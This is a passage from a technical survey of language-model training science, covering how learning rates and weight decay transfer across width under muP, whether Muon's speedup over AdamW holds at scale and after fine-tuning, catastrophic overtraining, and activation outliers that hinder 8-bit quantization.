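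*GQA-μP* (2026) also keeps ηλ constant but derives this from muP itself, arguing that decay and gradient updates should keep the same relative strength as width grows. On this reading, muP already implies independent decay, which removes the conflict over which decay to use but doesn't show that the alignment ratio keeps growing with width. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) agrees that muP describes only early training but recommends raising λ in proportion to √width. In the example with m = 8, the settled relative updates would then shrink by a factor of about 1.7, between the factor of 2.8 under standard decay and no change.

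A different explanation concerns the embedding layer, which looks up one vector for each token. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared muP with a standard setup that divides every layer's learning rate by width. The two differ in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations in transformers of width 128 to 2,048. Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard setup match muP. The lookup doesn't sum over the width, so there is no reason to lower this layer's learning rate as the network widens. Dividing that rate by width made training unstable, and the error in predicting the loss from width and learning rate was about three times as large as under muP.

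Kalra and Barkeshli offer this partly as a reply to Kosson and colleagues. They point out that some stable setups transferred well without weight decay, and that weight decay could not fix an unstable one. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because each kept fixed what the other varied. Kosson and colleagues held the embedding layer's learning rate constant across widths, so they never had the problem that Kalra and Barkeshli found. Kalra and Barkeshli divided the hidden layers' learning rate by width in every setup and kept ηλ constant whenever they used decay, so they never compared independent with standard decay. A user needs both a high enough learning rate for the embedding layer and a suitable weight decay.

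### Training length

Short experiments can't settle the argument about weight decay, because decay needs many updates to take effect. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) found that the best learning rate was the same at widths 256 and 1,024, to within a flat region around the optimum, with or without decay. But the runs lasted only 2,000 updates, which the paper acknowledges is too short for decay to act at the larger width. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant benefit from decay in runs of the same length. muP's assumptions hold best in such short runs, so a short proxy run is likely to support muP whichever form of decay the full run will use.

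The best weight decay may also depend on the amount of data. AdamW's weights are roughly a moving average of the updates from the last 1/(ηλ) steps. *How to Set AdamW's Weight Decay* found that the best averaging period was a roughly constant number of passes through the dataset, so a larger dataset needs less decay. With fixed depth and batch size, doubling the width quadruples the number of updates in compute-optimal training. If ηλ stays constant, the averaging period therefore becomes a smaller share of the run as width grows.

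Kalra and Barkeshli's results suggest that weight decay affects how well learning rates transfer. In compute-optimal runs without weight decay, errors in the transferred learning rate became less harmful as width grew, but this advantage largely disappeared at higher levels of decay. Making the product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ) fall as 1/width² reduced the shift in the best learning rate, but the loss curves still changed shape between widths. They used one random seed per setting and a single dataset, and they leave open how decay should scale with width.

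The peak learning rate also depends on training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best peak transfers across width under muP, but that longer runs work better with a smaller one. Its cube-root rule would roughly halve the learning rate for a run ten times as long. An experimenter who tunes on short runs and then trains for much longer will therefore use too high a learning rate, even where the division by width works perfectly.

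### When transfer saves compute

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) use the term weak transfer for cases where the best learning rate settles at a constant value as width grows. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, they show that weak transfer isn't enough to make small-scale tuning worthwhile. The rate might settle so slowly that a search on a small network gives a poor answer, and the experimenter would do better to spend the same compute tuning a moderately large network directly.

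Ghosh and colleagues compare two rates of convergence. As width n grows, the gap between the best achievable loss and its infinite-width limit shrinks as n^(−α), and the gap between the best hyperparameter setting and its own limit shrinks as n^(−β). Near the optimum, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the error in the setting, so transferring the setting from width n adds about n^(−2β) to the loss. Transfer is *fast* if this extra loss shrinks faster than the loss gap, meaning β > α/2. They prove that this is also the condition under which transfer eventually outperforms direct tuning with the same compute.

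In their four-layer Llama-style model, the loss gap shrank as n^(−0.52), so transfer is fast if β is above 0.26. If β = 1 and the compute budget grows a thousandfold, their theorem implies that the loss gap would shrink about 4.9-fold with direct tuning and 6.0-fold with transfer. With three settings to tune instead of one, direct tuning would shrink the gap only 3.6-fold, because the number of combinations in a grid search grows quickly with the number of settings. Transfer would still shrink it 6.0-fold. At β = 0.26, both methods give the same result when tuning one setting.

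Whether β is large enough depends on the problem. Ghosh and colleagues proved that transfer is fast for the strength of a penalty in a simple regression model with random features. They also trained a two-layer network under muP to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside a sphere. The best learning rate approached a limit, but so slowly that transfer had no advantage over direct tuning. In another artificial task, the best learning rate jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so consistent results at every smaller width would have misled an experimenter.

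Language models seem to be an easier case. The best learning rate that Ghosh and colleagues found at width 128 was still essentially optimal up to 2,048, the largest width they tested. To explain this, they broke each update into directions and ranked them by how much they changed the loss. The 60 strongest directions in each layer accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. Wider networks gained mainly from the remaining directions, which had little influence on the best learning rate. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative. The pattern was weaker with the Muon optimizer, and the learning rate also transferred less reliably.

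This explanation suggests where transfer might fail. In a small image classifier, the best learning rate was stable across widths for the easiest quarter of the test images but fell as width increased for the hardest 5 per cent. A learning rate tuned on average loss could therefore be wrong for someone who cares mainly about rare or difficult cases. *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* reports that the best learning rate for test performance also changed sharply between networks too small to fit their training data and networks large enough to fit it, though it was fairly consistent within each group.

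Mathematical proofs don't yet cover realistic training. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) cites a proof that the best learning rate converges under muP in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers. The paper itself studies shallow linear networks as width and training length grow together. Growing both is closer to how developers scale language models, but these networks are far simpler than language models.

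### A formula without a mechanism

An alternative to muP is to fit a formula to the best learning rates at several sizes without explaining them. The Step Law, introduced earlier for its batch sizes, gives the best peak learning rate as

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

for N parameters and D training tokens. Romanyukov and colleagues refitted it on 815 runs with models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters and got

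η = 0.0985 × N^(−0.508) × D^0.238.

The original formula's learning rate was about 5 times too high for the smallest of these models and 3.3 times too high for the largest. In the first round of experiments, the formula's settings raised the loss by a median of 3.6 per cent, compared with the 0.094 per cent that the Step Law paper reported within its own range.

If model size alone caused the discrepancy, the two formulas should agree near 59 million parameters, where the original range begins. At 20 tokens per parameter, they still differ there by a factor of about two. Either the relationship bends somewhere between 2 million and 59 million parameters, or some of the discrepancy comes from the different text and vocabulary or the shorter warmup. Romanyukov and colleagues used a single random seed, which adds uncertainty.

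The exponent matters more than the constant for extrapolating to larger models. For a model with 100 times as many parameters and the same amount of data, the original formula divides the learning rate by 27, while the refitted one divides it by 10. An experimenter who corrected the constant and fit the tiny models well could therefore still choose a learning rate 2.6 times too high for the larger model.

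Both formulas also raise the learning rate as the data grow, whereas *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* recommends lowering it for longer runs. Batch size may explain the difference, since the Step Law increases the batch along with the data, and larger batches usually allow a higher learning rate. A learning rate rule is therefore hard to interpret without its batch size rule.

### Using the rule without its explanation

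Kosson and colleagues still regard muP with independent weight decay as a valid and practical method, and their results support using it. Developers have good reason to expect a learning rate to transfer if they train a transformer with AdamW, keep the embedding layer's learning rate constant, use large batches and change only the width. This expectation is based on repeated tests in similar conditions and doesn't require the alignment assumptions to hold throughout training.

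Without a sound explanation, the developer can't use the theory to decide which changes are safe. Someone who relied on the derivation would have picked standard decay and got worse transfer. The measurements suggest that changing the batch size, warmup or training length could alter how long muP's assumptions hold or how soon weight decay takes over, so any of these changes calls for a new test. A change in depth also calls for one, because muP with independent decay gave poor results in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) when the target network was much deeper than the proxy.

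A useful test would compare at least two widths over runs long enough for weight decay to take effect, using the batch size and tokens per parameter planned for the large model. The experimenter could also record how quickly each layer's outputs change. If these rates of change match across widths early on but differ later, as they did under standard weight decay, the learning rate may fail to transfer in a longer run even if short runs agree on the best value. Small errors in the learning rate usually add little loss, since halving the error cuts the extra loss to about a quarter.

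## Whether the Muon optimizer keeps its advantage as models and training runs grow

Most of the learning-rate experiments described so far used AdamW. Developers of several large models have recently switched to Muon, which turns gradients into weight updates differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among these models and puts Muon's compute efficiency at about twice AdamW's. The usual explanation for this advantage doesn't involve parameter count, so a researcher who measures a gain in small models might expect the same gain in large ones. Careful comparisons have found smaller gains, and their results conflict on whether the gain shrinks as models grow.

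### Rescaling single weights or whole matrices

AdamW updates each weight separately. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight by about η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. A weight whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large.

Muon treats a layer's weights as a single matrix and keeps a running average of their gradients in another matrix, M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ. U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon orthogonalizes M by setting all the singular values to 1, which gives UVᵀ, then subtracts η × UVᵀ from the weights, where η is the learning rate. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Developers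 usually use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and any parameters that don't form a matrix.

Suppose M has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which gives singular values of 4 and 2. If the gradients have been steady, AdamW rescales every entry to 1. The result has singular values of 2 and 0, so the weaker direction gets no update. Muon produces the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which update both directions equally.

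Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) write in the NVIDIA report *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon helps because orthogonalization makes the strongest directions less dominant and because the update takes account of how a layer's weights work together. This applies equally to a matrix with 100 rows and one with 10,000. But the explanation isn't enough to work out how much faster training should be, or how the learning rate and weight decay should change as the matrix grows.

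### A speedup that shrank with size

The best-known evidence against a constant gain comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025. The researchers compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. All the models had 32 layers and differed only in width. The researchers defined speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needed.

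"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" showed that many earlier claims of speedups over AdamW relied on a poorly tuned baseline. Several papers had used the same AdamW settings for a 100-million-parameter model, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and the other optimizers that work on whole matrices reached that speedup in the smallest models, but it fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

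Small differences in loss have a large effect on these speedups. If loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 20 times as large:

dC/C = −(1/0.05) × dL/L.

A 2 per cent difference in loss therefore corresponds to a difference of about 40 per cent in compute, or nearer 50 per cent without the small-change approximation. A speedup of 1.4× corresponds to a loss about 1.7 per cent lower, and a negligible speedup of 1.1× to a loss about 0.5 per cent lower. At a loss of 3.2, the difference between the two is only about 0.04. In one of Wen and colleagues' own tuning examples, changing AdamW's warmup and batch size lowered the loss by almost as much, from 3.298 to 3.263.

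### Scaling the settings along with the model

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the speedup had shrunk because the settings for larger models were wrong. They used the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, tuned each optimizer extensively on a 190-million-parameter model, and then used scaling rules to choose the settings for larger models. Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4× up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers used the same learning rate and weight decay at every size, the speedup quickly disappeared.

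Under muP, AdamW's learning rate in the hidden layers falls as 1/width, while Muon's stays the same as width grows if a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs. This is because orthogonalization limits how strongly a Muon update can act in any direction. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon, with both learning rate and weight decay falling as 1/width, cut Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters to less than 1.1×.

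Weight decay is easier to get wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay, falls as 1/width in compute-optimal training. With AdamW, η already falls at that rate, so λ can stay fixed, but with Muon η stays fixed, so λ has to fall. A developer who uses λ = 0.1 at every size therefore gives AdamW about the right decay but gives Muon too much, and the excess grows with width. This makes the comparison between the two optimizers depend on model size, even if the benefit of orthogonalization doesn't.

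Weight decay may explain part of the disagreement. After their first round of tuning, Wen and colleagues classed it as a setting that AdamW needed to retune with scale and Muon did not. From then on, the only Muon setting they retuned was the learning rate. They describe a full sweep of settings at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW but none for Muon. But the first round did test different decay values for Muon on models of up to 520 million parameters, and a single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in every case. A gap of 0.0064 is equivalent to only about 4 per cent of compute, so poorly chosen weight decay probably can't account for much of the decline in Muon's advantage at those sizes.

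Other differences make it hard to decide between the two studies. Qiu and colleagues used batches of about 0.12 million tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues' tuned batches had at least 0.4 million. Qiu and colleagues also trained every model in their main comparison on 20 tokens per parameter, although they estimated the best ratio to be 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. Because the best ratios differ, comparing the optimizers at a single ratio can favour one of them.

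*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also points to weight decay. It introduces Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and each update instead of relying on weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW, and the advantage grew with training length. Muon with ordinary weight decay was still only about 10 per cent faster.

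Some of that gain comes from Hyperball rather than orthogonalization, since adding Hyperball to Adam also helped. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reports that changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule can reproduce Hyperball's training dynamics. Both results suggest that Muon's speedup shrank at least partly because of its settings, but they don't show that a well-tuned Muon keeps exactly the same speedup at every size.

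### A gain that shrinks or grows depending on tuning

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, November 2026) found that poor tuning can reverse the apparent trend with size. The study compared two versions of Muon rather than Muon with AdamW. One version kept weight decay constant, and the other reduced it as the learning rate fell. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and had 1.9, 3.9 and 15 million active parameters.

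When both versions used the same settings, the smallest model's loss was 0.035 bits per byte lower with the weakening decay, equivalent to a compute saving of 1.52×. Bits per byte is a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. After Xin tuned the learning rate and decay separately for each version, the difference fell to 0.0026 and the saving to 1.03×. More than 90 per cent of the apparent gain had come from settings that suited one version better than the other.

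For the comparison across model sizes, Xin tuned only the product of learning rate and weight decay in every model, including the smallest.

| Active parameters | Gain with shared settings | Gain after tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

An experimenter who used the shared settings would conclude that the gain shrinks with model size, while one who tuned both versions would conclude that it grows. The gain measured with the shared settings shrank because those settings were not as poorly suited to the larger models.

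The growth is less certain than the effect of tuning. The evidence for it comes from three model sizes, with only one run per setting at the two larger sizes. Several of the estimated best settings also lay outside the range that Xin tested. Extrapolating the settings from the two smaller models to the largest made the result worse by up to 0.0020 bits per byte, a large fraction of the gain under study. Measuring differences this small requires tuning at the larger size, even with a reasonable rule for scaling the settings.

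### Larger models and larger batches

Khona and colleagues tested Muon on two much larger models. One had 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent.

| Benchmarks | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
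|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon did at least as well as AdamW in seven of the eight comparisons, which counts against the prediction that it would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. But the results don't include a speedup to compare with 1.4× or 1.1×. Khona and colleagues chose Muon's learning rate by matching the average size of its updates to AdamW's, and they used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, the Muon run also used batches twice as large and, unlike the AdamW run, increased its batch size gradually at the start. The large gain in coding and the loss in mathematics could partly be due to these differences, or to chance variation between single runs.

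Khona and colleagues found that AdamW's performance deteriorated at very large batch sizes, while Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. They suggest that AdamW's estimates of the squared gradients become unreliable when the gradients contain little noise. Developers usually use larger batches in larger runs, so Muon's advantage could grow with scale for a reason that has little to do with model size. Batch size can also change the ranking of optimizers that work on whole matrices. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), a variant of SOAP had the lowest loss at the smallest batch size, but a variant of Shampoo had the lowest loss when the batch was about 16 times as large.

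Muon's advantage also persisted in image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, found that it improved the best image-quality score by 12.9 to 19.1 per cent over AdamW after the same number of updates. However, each update took longer, which could cancel the benefit for a given training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found the same problem in small models. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on language with equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time.

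This overhead also depends on scale. For a matrix with r rows and c columns, where r is the smaller number, orthogonalization takes arithmetic proportional to r²c. Processing a batch of B tokens through the same matrix takes arithmetic proportional to rcB. The relative overhead is therefore proportional to r/B, so it rises with width and falls with batch size. Small experiments with small batches can exaggerate it, while large runs add the overhead of moving whole matrices between processors.

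### More data per parameter

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Muon's speedup shrank as models grew but increased with the amount of data. The two trends could cancel out if a developer increased tokens per parameter along with model size.

The amount of data also changed which optimizer was best. Muon led at 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, generally overtook it at 160. SOAP also beat Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in models of 130 and 300 million parameters. Wen and colleagues conjecture that SOAP and Kron benefit in longer runs from tracking squared gradients, which Muon doesn't do.

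All these comparisons measured pretraining loss or base-model performance. Developers nearly always fine-tune a model before release, and the optimizer with the lower pretraining loss may not produce the better model after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. The models had 30 to 600 million parameters and trained on up to 154 billion tokens.

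For each model, they varied the fine-tuning settings and recorded the loss on both the new task and ordinary pretraining text. A high learning rate usually makes the model learn the task better but forget more, so each model has a curve of possible trade-offs. They compared these curves for models pretrained with AdamW and Muon. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss, but it had the better trade-off only when there was little pretraining data; once there was enough data, AdamW's was better.

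Li and colleagues report that this crossover came at 320 tokens per parameter in the 30-million-parameter model and at only 10 in the 600-million-parameter model when both learned a set of mathematical questions. The difference looks much smaller when measured in total tokens or in updates of about a million tokens each.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter at crossover | Total tokens | Updates |
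|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 320 | 9.6 billion | about 9,200 |
| 60 million | above 40 | above 2.4 billion | above 2,300 |
| 600 million | 10 | 6 billion | about 5,700 |

The ratio fell by a factor of 32, but the total number of tokens fell by a factor of only 1.6. The crossover may therefore depend mainly on how long a model trains and less on its size. Because the tested amounts of data were widely spaced and every model used the same batch size, these results can't separate the effects of tokens and updates. The crossover also varied with the fine-tuning dataset, but on all four datasets it came at lower ratios in larger models.

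Results in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) seem to conflict with this. Its models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one or eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. At eight times, which should be far beyond the crossover, models pretrained with Muon scored higher after fine-tuning than those pretrained with AdamW on all four benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, the best score was 33.8 per cent with Muon and 27.8 per cent with AdamW. Muon's lead was generally larger than at the compute-optimal amount. These scores measure only task performance, while Li and colleagues also counted the loss of pretraining knowledge, so both results could be right. But a developer who cares mainly about benchmark scores has little reason yet to avoid Muon in long runs.

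### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily fine-tuning disturbs a model's predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. They define the margin-to-spread ratio as

ρ = h/κ,

where h is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong tokens, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the correct token scores 8, and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4.

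If fine-tuning adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each score, the expected share of wrong tokens that stay below the correct one is at least

ρ²/(ρ² + 1 + 2σ²/κ²).

When the noise equals the spread, a ratio of 4 guarantees 84 per cent and a ratio of 3 guarantees 75 per cent. But this comparison assumes that the noise is proportional to the spread. A second model with a margin of 12 and a spread of 4 has a ratio of only 3, yet if both models receive noise of size 2, its guarantee is 86 per cent, slightly better than the first's. The guarantee is also too weak to show that a model will keep its top answer, because that answer changes if even one wrong token overtakes the correct one.

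To show why the optimizers might differ, Li and colleagues studied a single d × d matrix that stores N random facts. They compared Muon with plain gradient descent, which is easier to analyse than AdamW. After one update from zero, the ratios are approximately

- √(d/γ) × (1 − 1/γ) for gradient descent;
- 0.85 × √(d/γ) × (1 − 1/(10γ)) for Muon.

Here γ = N/d is the number of facts per dimension. Both ratios fall as γ grows. Gradient descent does badly when there are few facts because the facts involved in a particular comparison then account for much of the spread in its wrong scores. This disadvantage fades as γ grows, while Muon's factor of 0.85 remains. According to these leading terms, gradient descent overtakes Muon at around six facts per dimension. Its ratio eventually becomes about 18 per cent larger than Muon's.

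The language models showed the same trend as training data increased. Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining, and AdamW had the higher ratio after long pretraining. Across 72 models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how much random noise in the weights a model could tolerate. This makes it a useful measure of robustness, although the theorem covers only one update in a much simpler system.

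The theory explains the effect of model size less well. When Li and colleagues trained the simple matrix for many updates, gradient descent became more robust than Muon at γ ≈ 0.5 for d = 128, 1.3 for d = 256 and 11 for d = 512. Larger matrices needed more facts per dimension before the ranking changed, whereas larger language models needed fewer tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues explain the language-model result by noting that, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrinks and its extra forgetting grows as size increases. A researcher relying on the simple matrix would have correctly predicted the effect of more data but gotten the direction of the size effect wrong.

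### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even when the optimizer stays the same. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the version from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on a reasoning test. It performed no better than the version from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline catastrophic overtraining.

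The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but these models may not have trained for long enough to show it. Three trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a model of that size, compared with 3,000 for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model.

The saved versions also differed in learning rate, which fell steadily during the run. To rule out this difference as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. The same amount of random noise in the weights damaged models more if they had trained for longer. When the noise was large enough, more pretraining first improved the loss and then made it worse, because the growing fragility outweighed the better starting point. Fine-tuning at high learning rates had a similar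 effect.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect to the fall in the learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. A lower learning rate lets a model settle where the error surface curves more sharply, so the same change in the weights increases the error more. Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of training. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly when the learning rate began to fall. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

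Springer and colleagues' separate runs are harder to explain this way, since the learning rate reached zero in all of them and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. But a longer run with the same schedule shape also includes more updates at low learning rates, so both accounts could be partly right. How developers move from pretraining to fine-tuning also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the effect in OLMo-1B by introducing the fine-tuning objective gradually or by continuing to include some pretraining text.

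### Testing beyond 20 tokens per parameter

Many small experiments use 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train on far more. Llama 3 8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 30-million-parameter model trains on 600 million tokens, or about 570 updates in Li and colleagues' setup. Muon would look better there both before and after fine-tuning. A researcher would have to train for 16 times as long to see AdamW overtake Muon on the mathematical questions, and much longer than that to reach the ratio at which Springer and colleagues found overtraining in OLMo-1B.

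Matching Llama's ratio of tokens to parameters is feasible at this size because it would take 56 billion tokens, well below the longest run in Li and colleagues' study. But if the crossover depends on total tokens or updates, a small model trained at that ratio would be a poor guide to when the crossover happens in a larger one. A crossover at 6 to 10 billion tokens would come at about one token per parameter in an 8-billion-parameter model, so AdamW would have the better trade-off in any realistic run. If the crossover depended on the ratio alone, it would come at the same number of tokens per parameter in every model, which Li and colleagues' results rule out.

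To find out which quantity matters, a researcher could train at least three model sizes on several amounts of data and vary the batch size separately. Each optimizer would need its own learning rate and weight decay for each combination, and the comparison should include both base and fine-tuned models. These experiments would take far more compute than training a series of models at 20 tokens per parameter, where model size and training length always increase together.

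## Activation outliers attributed to model size

Researchers can mistakenly credit model size with an effect that depends largely on training. In 2022, researchers reported that extreme internal values became widespread in language models at about 6.7 billion parameters, where they made the models hard to compress. Researchers later produced or prevented such values without changing model size, by changing how the model was built and trained.

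### How one large value spoils the rest

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, whereas its weights stay fixed after training. Models usually store both in 16-bit formats. Quantization converts them to fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. An 8-bit format has only about 255 levels, so the conversion rounds each number to the nearest level.

A common method, absmax quantization, spaces the levels according to the largest value in a group:

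q = round(127 × x / max|x|).

Multiplying q by max|x|/127 recovers an approximation of x. The levels are 0.008 apart when the largest absolute value is 1 and 0.47 apart when it is 60.

| Original value | Recovered if the largest value is 1 | Recovered if the largest value is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.598 | −0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.803 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.94 |

A single outlier erases the smallest value and makes 0.8 and 1.0 indistinguishable. Using a separate scale for each token doesn't solve the problem, because outliers tend to occur in the same few dimensions of most tokens' vectors.

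### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, looked for outliers in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6 per cent of token positions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of token positions from 35 to 75 per cent.

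Quantization began to fail at about the same model size. With 8-bit weights and activations, the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 12.45 to 16.48, worse than the quantized 6.7-billion-parameter model's 14.13. The outliers occupied at most seven dimensions, and keeping those in 16 bits brought the larger model's perplexity back to 12.45.

This is weak evidence for a threshold in size. The models on either side of the jump differ by only 12 per cent in parameter count, and EleutherAI trained the smaller one while Meta trained the larger. Dettmers and colleagues also found that the number of outlier features rose steadily as perplexity fell, but didn't rise steadily with size. They concluded that size was only one of several factors, including the amount and quality of training data. Perplexity depends on all of these, so the correlation doesn't identify a cause, but it suggests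 that parameter count alone doesn't explain the outliers.

### Changing the training at a fixed size

Two public models of almost the same size gave another reason for doubt. OPT-175B lost much of its accuracy under simple 8-bit quantization, while BLOOM-176B lost little. They differed in too many ways for anyone to tell why, so Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained models with the same architecture and varied four settings:

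- weight decay, from 0.001 to 0.1;
- gradient clipping, which shrinks unusually large gradients, on or off;
- dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, from 0 to 0.8;
- the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision.

They trained 6-billion-parameter models for up to 75,000 updates, quantized the weights and activations to 8 bits, and measured the average relative change in scores on eight tests.

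| Comparison | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 or 0.001, without clipping | −0.09% | −1.36% |
| Clipping on or off, with weight decay 0.001 | +0.41% | −1.36% |
| bf16 or fp16, with weight decay 0.1 | +0.32% | −0.76% |
| bf16 or fp16, with weight decay 0.01 | +0.77% | −1.73% |
| Dropout 0 or 0.8 | +0.32% | −0.57% |

Rounding is unlikely to make a model better, so the gains of up to 0.77 per cent show roughly how large the noise is. More than half of the 0.76 per cent loss with fp16 came from three extra wrong answers on a 100-question test. The two largest losses are more convincing because in both models, accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell by more than 5 per cent.

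Ahmadian and colleagues then used the most favourable settings to train models of up to 52 billion parameters in full. They report that quantization reduced the largest model's performance by about 0.26 per cent, although their detailed results show its average score rising from 77.31 to 77.39. On three of the tests, its performance fell by 0.01 per cent, compared with about 42 per cent for OPT-66B, the OPT model closest in size. A model with far more than 6.7 billion parameters can therefore still quantize well.

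The experiments don't show that these four settings caused OPT's collapse. The worst 6-billion-parameter model lost less than 2 per cent, and nobody trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the unfavourable settings. They might do much more damage in a larger model, in which case size would be one of two interacting causes.

### What a null result at 410 million parameters means

Ahmadian and colleagues began with 410-million-parameter models, which would have needed far less compute, but quantization harmed them so little that there was almost no damage to compare, so they moved to 6 billion parameters. If they had stopped at the smaller size, they might have concluded that weight decay and number format had no effect on quantization.

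Suppose stronger weight decay halves the largest activation in models of every size. In a small model, it falls from 4 to 2, and the gap between 8-bit levels shrinks from 0.03 to 0.016. Both gaps are too small for rounding to change many answers. In a large model, it falls from 60 to 30, and the gap shrinks from 0.47 to 0.24, which could change many answers. The cause works the same way in both models, but an accuracy test would detect it only in the large one, much as floor effects hid the influence of fact frequency in small models. A null result in a small model therefore doesn't refute a scale-independent cause unless the experiment could have detected its effect at that size.

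A more demanding test can sometimes reveal the effect without a larger model. Rounding the weights of the fully trained 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits cut its average score from 59.4 to 55.9. That drop was large enough that differences between training settings could show, but the test covered only damage from rounding the weights, since the activations stayed at higher precision.

Researchers can also measure the outliers directly. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate:

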